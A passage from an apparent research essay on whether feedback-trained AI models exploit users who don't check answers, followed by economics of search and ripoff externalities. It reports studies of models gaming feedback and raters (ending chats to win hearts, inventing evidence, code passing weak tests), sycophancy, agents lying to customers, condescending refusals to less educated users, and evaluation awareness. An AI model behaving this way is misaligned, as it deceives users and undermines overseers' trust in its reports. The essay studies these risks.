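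Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably correct for this, and sometimes gave the more harmful reply a higher score.

The comparison is limited because people who rate conversations may differ from people who don't, and some users may sincerely want an assistant to decide for them. Users may also have given a high rating for something other than the harmful part of the conversation. Still, the pattern matches what the simulations assumed about a minority of users. Sharma and colleagues also found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. That is well below 2 percent, and not every vulnerable person is gameable, but out of 100 million daily conversations, it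 would be about 300,000.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on real reactions from users of its chatbot, who attach a heart to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of the model.

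| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72 percent |
| 0.1 | +9.7 percent | −4 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 0.3 | +28 percent | −16 percent | 2.8 percent |

The goodbyes are a small example of a model exploiting its feedback. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes when the user had barely begun. Safety scores fell too, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. People leave hearts on answers that seem correct, which can include false ones.

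Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. A more cheerful tone for everyone could produce this pattern without targeting, because users already tended to leave hearts in emotional conversations. Han and colleagues at Meta didn't test whether the model treated different users differently. Their experiment confirms that ratings from a tiny share of messages can change how a model behaves toward everyone, and that other training signals limit the change without preventing it.

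### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of this kind came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

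OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks made a model update sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the ratings from the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

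Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it in a trial, so a good trial result is weak evidence that the model has become more honest.

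OpenAI described a general shift in the model's behavior rather than targeting of particular users, and did not report comparing different kinds of users. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Other sources offer evidence that a model can single out vulnerable people, though not always because of feedback training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 of 15 models used a customer's distress or money troubles to push a hidden goal, but they did so because a business had given them that goal.

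GPT-4o's shift toward flattery probably ended sooner because users who dislike flattery received as much of it as those who enjoy it, so they could complain in the first days, while OpenAI was watching user feedback.

### Longer-term feedback

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that please at first and disappoint later, such as a false booking confirmation. But a system that learns from long-term feedback can also improve that feedback by changing the user.

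Researchers first studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos that people see. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it user tampering when a system influences a person's opinions or interests to make that person easier to please. By their test, a system is exploiting user tampering if its recommendations differ from what it would have learned to recommend had its choices not affected people's preferences.

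In their simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and earned a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more committed to their own side, raising their chance of clicking on its articles to as much as 75 percent. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, the method of learning from experience that Bashir and colleagues also used.

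The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify which side a user was on. During the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. After that it could return to left-wing articles, which by then drew more clicks. For the strongly left-wing user, this strategy loses about two clicks in the second quarter and can gain up to five in the second half. The recommender treated right-wing users the same way with the sides reversed, but it did not do this to the centrist user.

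The study assumed the polarizing effect, and its five invented users don't represent the public. But one finding does carry over to chatbots. The recommender started with no information about any user, used its first few recommendations to identify the type of user, and chose later ones accordingly. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, which would give a chatbot a similar opportunity, but training became too unstable to produce more harm than training on one or two exchanges did. Better training methods may fix this instability.

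### Raters the model doesn't know

Developers can avoid much of the targeting problem by paying people to rate answers instead of relying on the user who asked. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply. It can't learn to flatter gullible raters and be honest with strict ones, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. In the terms used earlier, anonymous raters push a model toward a uniform system. This protection weakens when raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did in some of Anthropic's early work, because what they write gives the model cues about them.

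Anonymity doesn't stop a model from misleading all raters at once. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on ratings described at the start.) One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge work the models had produced before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers ten, and both earned more for correct judgments.

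| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0 percent | 65.1 percent |
| Questions, general ratings by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena | 46.7 percent | 70.2 percent |
| Programs, two easy tests in place of a human rater | 29.6 percent | 47.9 percent |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. On the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests the evaluators had time to write.

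The evaluators weren't careless. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the models were trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators got worse at judging, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors fooled people far less often, so the problem was the ratings rather than the training method.

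These people were vigilant by any ordinary standard, but they ran out of time while still willing to check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, too long to read properly in three minutes. With more time they would probably have caught more errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill. Most users, however, spend less than three minutes checking an answer and aren't paid to get it right.

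The earlier example, in which a right answer wins once 29 percent of raters check, assumed that checkers always spot the error. But the programmers caught only about 70 percent of wrong programs before training and 52 percent afterwards, so the share of raters who have to check rises as the model gets better at producing errors they miss.

More careful raters wouldn't solve every problem of this kind. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that a comparison records which answer won but not why. If a model's best answers also promote a brand, raters will choose them for their quality, and training will reinforce the promotion along with the quality. A model can also learn to recognize, from the question itself, when raters won't have time to check the answer. Ruth and Tomas would then get equally bad answers to those questions, and Tomas would need more than a few minutes to notice.

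## Whether released models treat less careful users differently

Williams and colleagues trained models to treat some users worse. Researchers usually test whether released models already do this by asking a model the same question several times, changing only the information it gets about the user, and comparing the answers.

### Invented biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran this test on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. Before each question they placed a short first-person biography, or nothing as a control. One invented user was a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another, Alexei, came from a small Russian village, wrote broken English and liked fishing and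 repairing old cars.

On TruthfulQA, all three models answered fewer questions correctly for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no biography. These biographies differed in many ways, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies that kept the hobbies and style nearly the same but changed the education. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions answered correctly.

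| User described | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, little education | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, little education | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell by 26 points for the Iranian with little education, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama 3 scored lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so the presence of a biography, rather than its content, may have lowered its score.

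Claude lost some points by refusing to answer. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent of questions asked without a biography. The researchers read the refusals and judged 44 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with under 1 percent for highly educated users. Claude wouldn't tell Alexei on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, because the question had nothing to do with fishing or old cars, but it gave other users the correct answer.

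A refusal is unfair to Alexei, but it differs from the conditional treatment that would be advantageous in the earlier models, because even someone who never checks answers will notice a refusal and can ask elsewhere.

### Tests on newer models

The peer-reviewed version by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) covers the same three models. No one seems to have published a rerun of the test with their biographies on models from 2025 or 2026, but several related tests suggest that some gaps remain.

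*The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports how 15 models performed on a test of emotional reasoning after receiving user profiles as stored memories. The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Several of the better models scored highest when the profile described a wealthy, well-connected user. The gaps were smaller in versions that reason before answering. Personalization can also do harm without favoring one group of users over another. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports simulations in which small language models played learners, and those with personalized teachers had 10.5 percent lower factual accuracy on average.

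Weak English still leads to worse answers, at least in open models. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help from Chinese speakers, had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. They rated several aspects of fluency, such as spelling and word choice, from 1 to 4. Each extra point on one aspect raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. The requests contained no biography. The least fluent ones were often vaguer, so the models may have had less information to use. Another model rated the responses, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55).

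Users who ask in a language other than English can face a different disadvantage, and its size varies by task. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. The models scored at most 2.5 points higher in English, and Claude scored 0.2 points higher in Persian. But in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tests AI agents on longer tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded on its first attempt at 63 percent of one group of tasks in English and 52 percent in Spanish.

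People with less education or weaker English therefore probably still get worse service from some models. But none of the newer tests reproduces the 26-point drop that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found when they described a user to Claude 3 Opus.

### Users who say they don't check

Education and language skill may be related to how much users check a model's answers, but they don't measure it directly. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a few participants who knew little about AI assumed that a chatbot was right even when it flattered them without evidence. Still, if a model gives Alexei worse answers, it is biased against people who write like him, whether or not they check.

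*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of checking itself. Its many invented users included skeptical and credulous ones. For a question about where a scientist studied medicine, the skeptic was a medical historian who requires official university records, and the credulous user was a casual Wikipedia reader who doesn't check sources or dates. The researchers also told the models to be objective. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of nearly 1,000 factual questions each, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA.

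| Questions | Model | No description | Skeptical user | Credulous user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Claude Sonnet 3 | 87.6 | 78.3 | 49.4 |
| TriviaQA | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 87.0 |
| TriviaQA | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 3 | 12.2 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.1 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 14.5 |

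On TriviaQA, the score gap between users described as skeptical and those described as credulous was 29 points in Sonnet 3, 2 points in Haiku 3.5 and absent in Sonnet 3.5. On SimpleQA, either description roughly halved Sonnet 3.5's score, and the small difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. Being described as skeptical therefore gave users little protection with Sonnet 3.5, the most capable of the three models.

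Even the large gap in Sonnet 3 doesn't look like exploitation. The model often lectured credulous users about critical thinking instead of answering them. It scored even lower, 42 percent, for a user described as a conspiracy theorist who distrusts official records, and only 60 percent when the user's description had nothing to do with the question. Reading level still made a difference in Sonnet 3.5, which scored 53.8 percent on very hard science questions for advanced readers and 48.5 percent for beginners.

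The skeptical and credulous users differed in expertise as well as in checking, and each model wrote its own descriptions of them, which makes the models harder to compare. A cleaner test would give both users the same job and background and change only a sentence about whether they check. Skeptical users also got more references. That is a reasonable response to someone who asks for evidence, but it makes checking easiest for the people who least need encouragement to do it.

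### Customer-service agents with a reason to lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which, unlike the tests above, gives models an incentive to answer wrongly. Eighteen models played customer-service agents in eight areas, including refunds, security deposits and debt collection. In one scenario, a customer closing an account wants a refund to the original card. The shop's policy promises this, but the shop would rather give store credit.

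Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the policy entitles the customer to. If it answers correctly, a later denial can't be due to ignorance. The model then works under one of three sets of instructions. The first tells it to follow the policy accurately. The second adds a private note that cash refunds will count against its performance, but doesn't mention lying. The third orders it to deny the refund and invent a reason. The customer is owed something in 64 of the 112 test cases, and a denial is correct in the other 48. Each model handles every case under all three sets of instructions and at three levels of customer trust, for a total of 1,008 conversations.

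The customer is also a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Its "initial trust" is set to 0.85, 0.50 or 0.20, which determines how readily it checks the agent's claims. Above 0.66, the customer generally accepts the agent's claims without checking. From 0.33 to 0.66, it might look up the policy once, and below 0.33 it often looks it up. All customers have the same means of looking things up. The agent isn't given the trust number, so it can only infer the customer's trust from the conversation.

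Initial trust made almost no difference to how often the agents lied. The table shows averages for the 11 models that lied to low-trust customers in at least a fifth of cases when they had only the private note. A lie generally counted as successful if the customer missed it and didn't get what they were owed.

| | Private note, low trust | Private note, high trust | Order to lie, low trust | Order to lie, high trust |
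|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the agent lied | about 38 percent | about 38 percent | about 91 percent | about 91 percent |
| Lies the customer caught | 72 percent | 32 percent | 95 percent | 57 percent |
| Lies that succeeded | 18 percent | 58 percent | 5 percent | 43 percent |

With only the private note, the 18 models lied on average 24.3 percent of the time to low-trust customers and 24.1 percent of the time to high-trust ones. The models differed far more from one another. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases at every level of trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied somewhat more to high-trust customers than to low-trust ones (16 percent versus 9), and Llama 3.3 70B somewhat less (22 percent versus 32). Each of these figures is based on at most 64 cases, so the differences for Gemini and Llama could easily be due to chance.

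Trusting customers were still deceived more often. Multiplying the rates in the table gives a successful lie in about 7 percent of low-trust customers' cases and about 22 percent of high-trust customers' cases. The agents were equally dishonest with everyone, and the difference came from the customers' checking. Here, Tomas's skepticism protects him but doesn't reduce the number of lies Ruth hears.

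### How much the null result rules out

Lies to high-trust customers succeeded three times as often, so agents that were good at targeting would have gained by lying to them more. The result is therefore evidence against a strong habit of targeting trusting users, though an average difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

The agents may also have had too little information to tell which customers would check. An agent often has to decide whether to lie before the customer reacts, and a customer who would check may begin with a similar request to one who wouldn't. Trust also changes during the test. Each customer goes through 14 cases in a row, and catching a lie lowers trust by 0.10 plus 0.45 times its current level. After one caught lie, a customer who started at 0.85 drops to 0.37 and becomes cautious. Some "high-trust" customers were therefore no longer very trusting by the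 later cases, although the large differences in detection show that the groups stayed distinct.

More importantly, the agents weren't learning during the test. A model that doesn't target trusting users might start to if its training rewarded the lies that worked. The researchers did train Llama 3.1 8B on conversations that ended the way the company preferred, and its rate of lying rose only from 51 to 52 percent. But they tested the trained model only on customers with medium trust, so they couldn't tell whether it had begun to single out the most trusting ones.

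Recent models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, which could make a benchmark of how they treat less careful users too reassuring. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. This shows that models can be sensitive to scrutiny by evaluators, but not that they exploit users who don't check.

### Four explanations for worse answers

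When a model does give some users worse answers, at least four explanations are possible. They predict different errors.

| Explanation | Where answers should get worse | A test that would help isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns copied from training text | For people whom writers often portray as ignorant, whatever the topic | Compare the model before and after training on ratings |
| Agreement with the user's apparent views | Where the user seems to hold a false belief | Have the same user state different wrong beliefs |
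| Safety rules applied by type of user | On sensitive topics, mostly through refusals and warnings | Vary vulnerability but keep education and nationality the same |
| Rewarded exploitation | Where a bad answer pays and the user is unlikely to catch it | Vary only how likely the user is to check, before and after training on feedback |

Copying the user is the explanation that best fits the strangest replies. Claude 3 Opus sometimes answered rural users in an imitation of their own dialect, as though it were continuing a story about them. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding an irrelevant description of the user changed whether the answer was right. In 868, the model claimed not to know something, often after answering the same question correctly without the description. In 35, it took on the user's identity. After reading that the user was an orthodontist, one model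 said its own knowledge was limited to dentistry and it couldn't name the river that flows through the Iron Gate gorge. Zhou and colleagues found a milder form of imitation, in which models mirrored users' weak organization and limited vocabulary but not their spelling mistakes.

Other errors come from the model agreeing with the user. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025), four models generally endorsed myths most when the prompt expressed belief in them and least when it was very skeptical. Agreement may also explain why GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users on the TruthfulQA questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses, but not on the rest. It is a less natural explanation for wrong answers on a science exam, where the user hasn't expressed a view. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent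 Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes a way to distinguish agreement from a general loss of accuracy. The user insists on one randomly chosen wrong answer out of nine. If the model has only become less accurate, its errors should be spread across all nine, but if it is agreeing with the user, it should choose the user's answer more often than the other eight.

A model's tendency to agree can also hurt educated users more. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* used 1,000 school math problems that Llama 2 13B had answered correctly before the user insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave in 62 percent of the time. Adjusting its internal state to represent the user as educated raised this to 97 percent, and adjusting it the other way lowered it to 39 percent. In a follow-up in which the user was right, the model accepted 99.5 percent of corrections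 when it represented the user as educated and 64 percent when it represented the user as uneducated. These results come from a single old model, but they suggest that a less educated user who checks an answer and finds a mistake may have more trouble getting the model to correct it.

Safety rules could explain Claude's refusals to discuss bombs, drugs or reproductive health with Alexei and similar users. Developers have some reason to take vulnerability into account, because giving everyone the same answer can leave some people less safe. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a model acting as judge rated health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 5 out of 7 for safety when given no information about the user. It rated the same advice at 3 when told that the user was highly vulnerable. But lack of schooling isn't a medical risk, and a rule that withheld information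 because of it wouldn't protect anyone. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) describes a study design that could detect such a rule by pairing questions from an eating disorder forum with biographies that vary the user's vulnerability, body mass index, gender and race.

Rewarded exploitation has the least direct support in released models. Claude refused to explain ovulation to a man from a village, but nobody benefited from the refusal. When the agents in KnownLieBench had a reason to deceive, they didn't target the customers least likely to check. Jiang and colleagues did find models using customers' distress to push a business's hidden goal, but distressed customers may still check what a model tells them.

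These explanations can also overlap. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters with little expertise prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and that models may learn from these preferences to give less educated users less accurate answers. In that case, rewards would have taught the model to agree with users. Researchers can't tell where the habit came from by looking only at the finished model's answers, so they would need to compare versions from before and after training on ratings.

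An arbitrary cue, like the red armbands in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, would also help. Writers don't usually associate red armbands with gullibility, so stereotypes would be an unlikely explanation. But outsiders can't easily run such a test on a released product, because they don't know which harmless details happened to coincide with uncritical feedback during its training.

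## When careful customers protect careless ones, and when they do not

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI product exploits its less careful users, partly because a bad answer, unlike a bad deal, doesn't show up on a bill. Economists have long studied a similar question in ordinary markets, where some customers compare offers and read the terms, others do neither, and sellers know that both kinds exist.

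*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) surveys models of markets with both careful and careless customers, and compares what happens as the share of careful ones grows. In some markets everyone gets a better deal, because sellers have to compete for the careful customers and offer the same terms to the rest. This benefit is a *search externality*. In others everyone gets a worse deal, because sellers had been using careless customers' overpayments to lower their advertised prices. The benefit customers get from other people's overpaying is a *ripoff externality*. In a third group of markets the share makes no difference, often because sellers can deal with the two kinds of customer separately. Small changes in a model's assumptions can turn one of these cases into another.

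### Why sellers mix high and low prices

In *A Model of Sales*, Varian (1980) set out to explain why a store sells an appliance at the regular price for weeks and then cuts the price by a quarter. In his model, informed customers know every store's price, perhaps from newspaper advertisements, and go to the cheapest. Uninformed customers choose a store at random and buy unless the price is more than the product is worth to them.

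Armstrong gives a simple example with two sellers who have no costs and customers who will all pay up to 1. Half of the customers are informed, meaning that they compare prices. If both sellers charge 1, each earns 0.5. A seller who drops the price to 0.99 wins all the informed customers, keeps half of the uninformed ones and earns about 0.74. The rival then has a reason to go lower still. The undercutting stops at 1/3, where the cheaper seller serves three quarters of the market and earns 0.25, the same as it would earn by charging 1 to its uninformed customers alone. Below 1/3, a seller earns more by going back to 1, and then the undercutting starts again.

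Since no fixed price is safe from undercutting, each seller varies its price unpredictably. The probability F(p) that a seller charges p or less satisfies

[σ × (1 − F(p))^(n − 1) + (1 − σ) / n] × p = (1 − σ) / n,

where σ is the informed share and n the number of sellers. The left side is what a seller earns at price p. It always gets its portion of the uninformed customers, and it gets all the informed ones if the other n − 1 sellers charge more. The right side is what it earns by charging 1 and serving only uninformed customers. Every price that a seller uses must earn the same amount, since otherwise the seller would drop the less profitable ones.

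Solving the equation for two sellers gives these average prices.

| Informed share | Average price, informed customers | Average price, uninformed customers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 50 percent | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 80 percent | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 95 percent | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Uninformed customers pay only a little more than informed ones, and both pay less as the informed share grows. This effect is called the search externality, and it is how Tomas helps Ruth when a system treats them alike. The protection grows gradually here, whereas in the earlier models developers switched from unsafe to safe once enough users checked. It also holds only on average, so even when 80 percent of customers are informed, a seller charges more than 0.5 about one time in eight.

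The protection depends on each store charging everyone the same price on a given day. Varian points out that a store would like to charge informed customers a low price and uninformed customers a high one. Because it can't, it tends to alternate between very high and very low prices.

Some evidence suggests that the model describes real behavior. Armstrong cites a laboratory experiment in which people played the sellers and computers played the customers, and the results came quite close to the model's predictions. He also cites a study of headache remedies in which 9 percent of doctors bought the branded product, compared with 26 percent of other customers, although the cheaper generic was chemically identical. That study's model suggests that brand-name prices would fall if more people shopped like doctors.

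Adding sellers can raise the price that uninformed customers pay. If half of the customers are informed and the number of sellers rises from two to four, the average price falls from 0.45 to 0.35 for informed customers but rises from 0.55 to 0.65 for uninformed ones. A seller with three rivals is less likely to have the lowest price, so it has more reason to concentrate on customers who don't compare prices. Sellers' total income equals the uninformed share of customers, 1 − σ, regardless of the number of sellers, so the informed customers' savings come from the higher prices uninformed customers pay.

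### Why some people don't bother to compare

So far the informed share has been fixed. Now suppose that anyone can learn both sellers' prices, but doing so takes time and effort worth 0.05. People will compare prices only if they expect to save at least that much.

The saving is the gap between the two price columns in the table. It is zero when nobody is informed, because both sellers charge 1. It peaks at about 0.10 when about 63 percent of customers are informed, and returns to zero when everyone is, because competition drives both prices down to cost. People therefore keep becoming informed until the saving falls to 0.05, which happens when about 95 percent are informed. At that point, an informed customer spends about 0.05 on the product and 0.05 on finding it, while an uninformed customer spends about 0.10 on the product.

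The last 5 percent benefit from other customers' price comparisons without making any themselves. If a few more people compared prices, customers as a group would be better off, but no individual would gain by doing so. Customers also can't all end up informed, because prices would then be identical and comparing them would be wasted effort, just as sampling is in the trust game once all partners are reliable.

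The informed share can also collapse. If it falls below about 18 percent, comparing prices saves less than the 0.05 needed to make it worthwhile, so people stop and both sellers charge 1. More sellers can help prevent this. If becoming informed takes effort worth 1/5, nobody does it when there are two sellers. With four, prices differ enough that about 97.5 percent can find it worthwhile, and everyone spends about 0.22. More sellers therefore hurt uninformed customers when the informed share is fixed, but may help everyone when people can choose whether to become informed.

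Sellers benefit from making comparison harder. Armstrong describes an extension in which two sellers can each present their price in one of two formats, and some customers can't compare prices across formats. If both sellers used the same format, competition would push prices down to cost, so each keeps changing its format unpredictably. A rule requiring a common format would end both the confusion and the sellers' profit.

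### A price cap that raises prices

When 95 percent of customers are informed, most people pay a low price, but an unlucky few pay up to ten times as much. Suppose a regulator tries to protect them by forbidding any price above 1/4.

If the informed share stayed the same, the cap would cut both prices and the saving from comparing them to a quarter of their former levels. The largest possible saving would fall from about 0.10 to about 0.026, which is less than the 0.05 it takes to become informed. People therefore stop comparing, and both sellers charge the maximum of 0.25. Customers spend 0.25 instead of 0.10, and sellers earn about five times as much as before.

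A looser cap also does harm. With a cap of 0.5, the same calculation gives an informed share of about 74 percent and an average outlay of about 0.17. Only a cap below about 0.10 would leave customers better off than no cap. A regulator would need to know the sellers' costs fairly well to set one that low.

Credit card rate caps may be a real case. For much of the period from 1979 to 1989, average credit card interest rates were higher in American states that capped them than in states that didn't. The economists who documented this thought the cap had given lenders an obvious rate to settle on without an explicit agreement. Armstrong offers another possible explanation, that customers searched less, and the difference in average rates is consistent with both. Armstrong's explanation resembles a result from Bashir and colleagues' model, in which users responded to a moderately higher penalty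 for unsafe developers by checking less, so safety didn't improve.

### When careless customers pay for the bargain

Informed customers in Varian's model keep down the single price that everybody pays. Many products also come with charges that fall only on people who fail to avoid them, such as late fees, overdraft fees or the £70 that Ryanair charged in 2014 for checking in at the airport.

Suppose that a product costs C to supply and that each careless customer ends up paying an extra R, which careful customers know how to avoid. If sellers compete until they just break even, the advertised price is

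P = C − (1 − σ) × R,

where σ is now the share of careful customers. If C is 100, R is 50 and 80 percent of customers are careful, the advertised price is 90. Careful customers pay 90 and careless ones pay 140. If the careful share rises to 90 percent, there is less fee income to subsidize the advertised price, so careful customers pay 95 and careless ones 145. Each group pays more when more people are careful, which is the ripoff externality. A person who learns to avoid the fee still saves a lot, but that person's caution makes the product more expensive for everyone else.

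British bank accounts worked much like this in 2006. About three quarters of account holders paid no charges for unauthorized overdrafts, while 1.4 million customers paid more than £500 each. These charges supplied about 30 percent of the banks' revenue from such accounts and helped pay for free banking for everyone else. Few of those who paid had expected to. Careful customers in such a market have reason to oppose limits on the fees, even though Armstrong's model implies that limits would make customers as a whole better off.

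Extra charges don't always have this effect. In another of Armstrong's models, careful customers look at the price of the extra before they choose a seller, and each seller has to charge everyone the same for it. In his example, the price of the extra is 0.50 when nobody looks, 0.33 when half of the customers do and zero when all of them do. Careful customers protect careless ones in this model because they leave a seller over a bad term, whereas careful airline passengers check in online and fly with the same airline.

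Vigilant users of an AI system can help protect trusting ones if they complain or cancel, because that puts pressure on the developer in a way that quietly correcting the system's errors does not. If a free chatbot earned money by steering people toward overpriced products, the trusting users who bought them would be funding the service for those who ignored its recommendations.

Information about prices makes sellers compete harder, but information about which product suits whom can make them compete less, so better-informed customers can hurt one another even when nobody is tricking anyone. Suppose that two sellers offer different products, and that each product has a 50 percent chance of suiting a given customer, who then values it at 2. If nobody can tell in advance which product will suit them, the products seem interchangeable, so the sellers compete the price down to zero and customers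 gain 1 on average. If everyone can tell, many customers want only one of the two products, so sellers can charge more and the average gain drops to 0.5. Yet knowing in advance is worth about 0.5 to each customer whatever the others do, so everyone wants to know, and they all end up worse off than if nobody could tell.

### A bank that knows who will make mistakes

The protection and the subsidy both depend on sellers making the same offer to informed and uninformed customers. If sellers in Varian's model could charge one price to customers who arrive through a comparison website and another to those who walk in, the first group would pay only the seller's cost and the second would pay the highest price they would accept, whatever the share of informed customers.

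Sellers rarely know for certain which customers are careless, but they may have clues. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) study what happens when firms use such clues to offer customers different terms according to how likely they are to make mistakes.

In one example, a single bank charges a maintenance fee for an account and a fee of *a* dollars for each dollar overdrawn. Providing the account costs the bank nothing. Customers value an account without overdrafts at $3, and they plan to overdraw by 2 − *a* dollars because overdrafts are sometimes useful. Naive customers overdraw by $2 more than they planned, for instance by mistiming a bill, and get no benefit from the extra $2.

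Raising the overdraft fee brings in an unexpected 2a from each naive customer. It also discourages useful overdrafts, which makes the account worth a²/2 less to everyone, so the bank has to lower the maintenance fee to keep its customers. If a share α of customers are naive, the bank's profit per customer is

5 − a²/2 + 2αa,

which is highest when a = 2α. The more likely a customer is to be naive, the higher the fee.

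Suppose that 10 percent of customers are naive and the rest are careful. A bank that can't tell the two groups apart charges everyone an overdraft fee of $0.20 per dollar overdrawn. If it can tell them apart perfectly, it charges careful customers nothing and naive ones $2 per dollar. The table shows the results in dollars per customer, both for this bank and for the same market with perfect competition.

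| | Same offer for everyone | Separate offers |
|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fee, careful customers | 0.20 | 0 |
| Overdraft fee, naive customers | 0.20 | 2 |
| Net benefit to a careful customer, single bank | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit to a naive customer, single bank | −0.40 | −4 |
| Net benefit to a careful customer, competing banks | 5.02 | 5 |
| Net benefit to a naive customer, competing banks | 4.62 | 3 |
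| Total welfare, including bank profits | 4.98 | 4.80 |

Careful customers had unknowingly kept the fee low for naive ones, because a high fee would have made the account less attractive to the 90 percent who rarely slip up. Once the bank can separate the groups, naive customers lose ten times as much. Averaged over all customers, their loss grows by 0.36. The bank gains half of this increase. The other half is wasted because naive customers no longer plan any of the overdrafts that would have been useful to them when they see a $2 fee.

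If heavy users overdrew on purpose because they valued the convenience, the bank could charge them more up front for an account with free overdrafts, and nothing would be wasted. But naive customers won't pay up front for overdrafts they don't expect to make, so the bank can profit from their mistakes only through the overdraft fee.

### Why competition doesn't remove the harm

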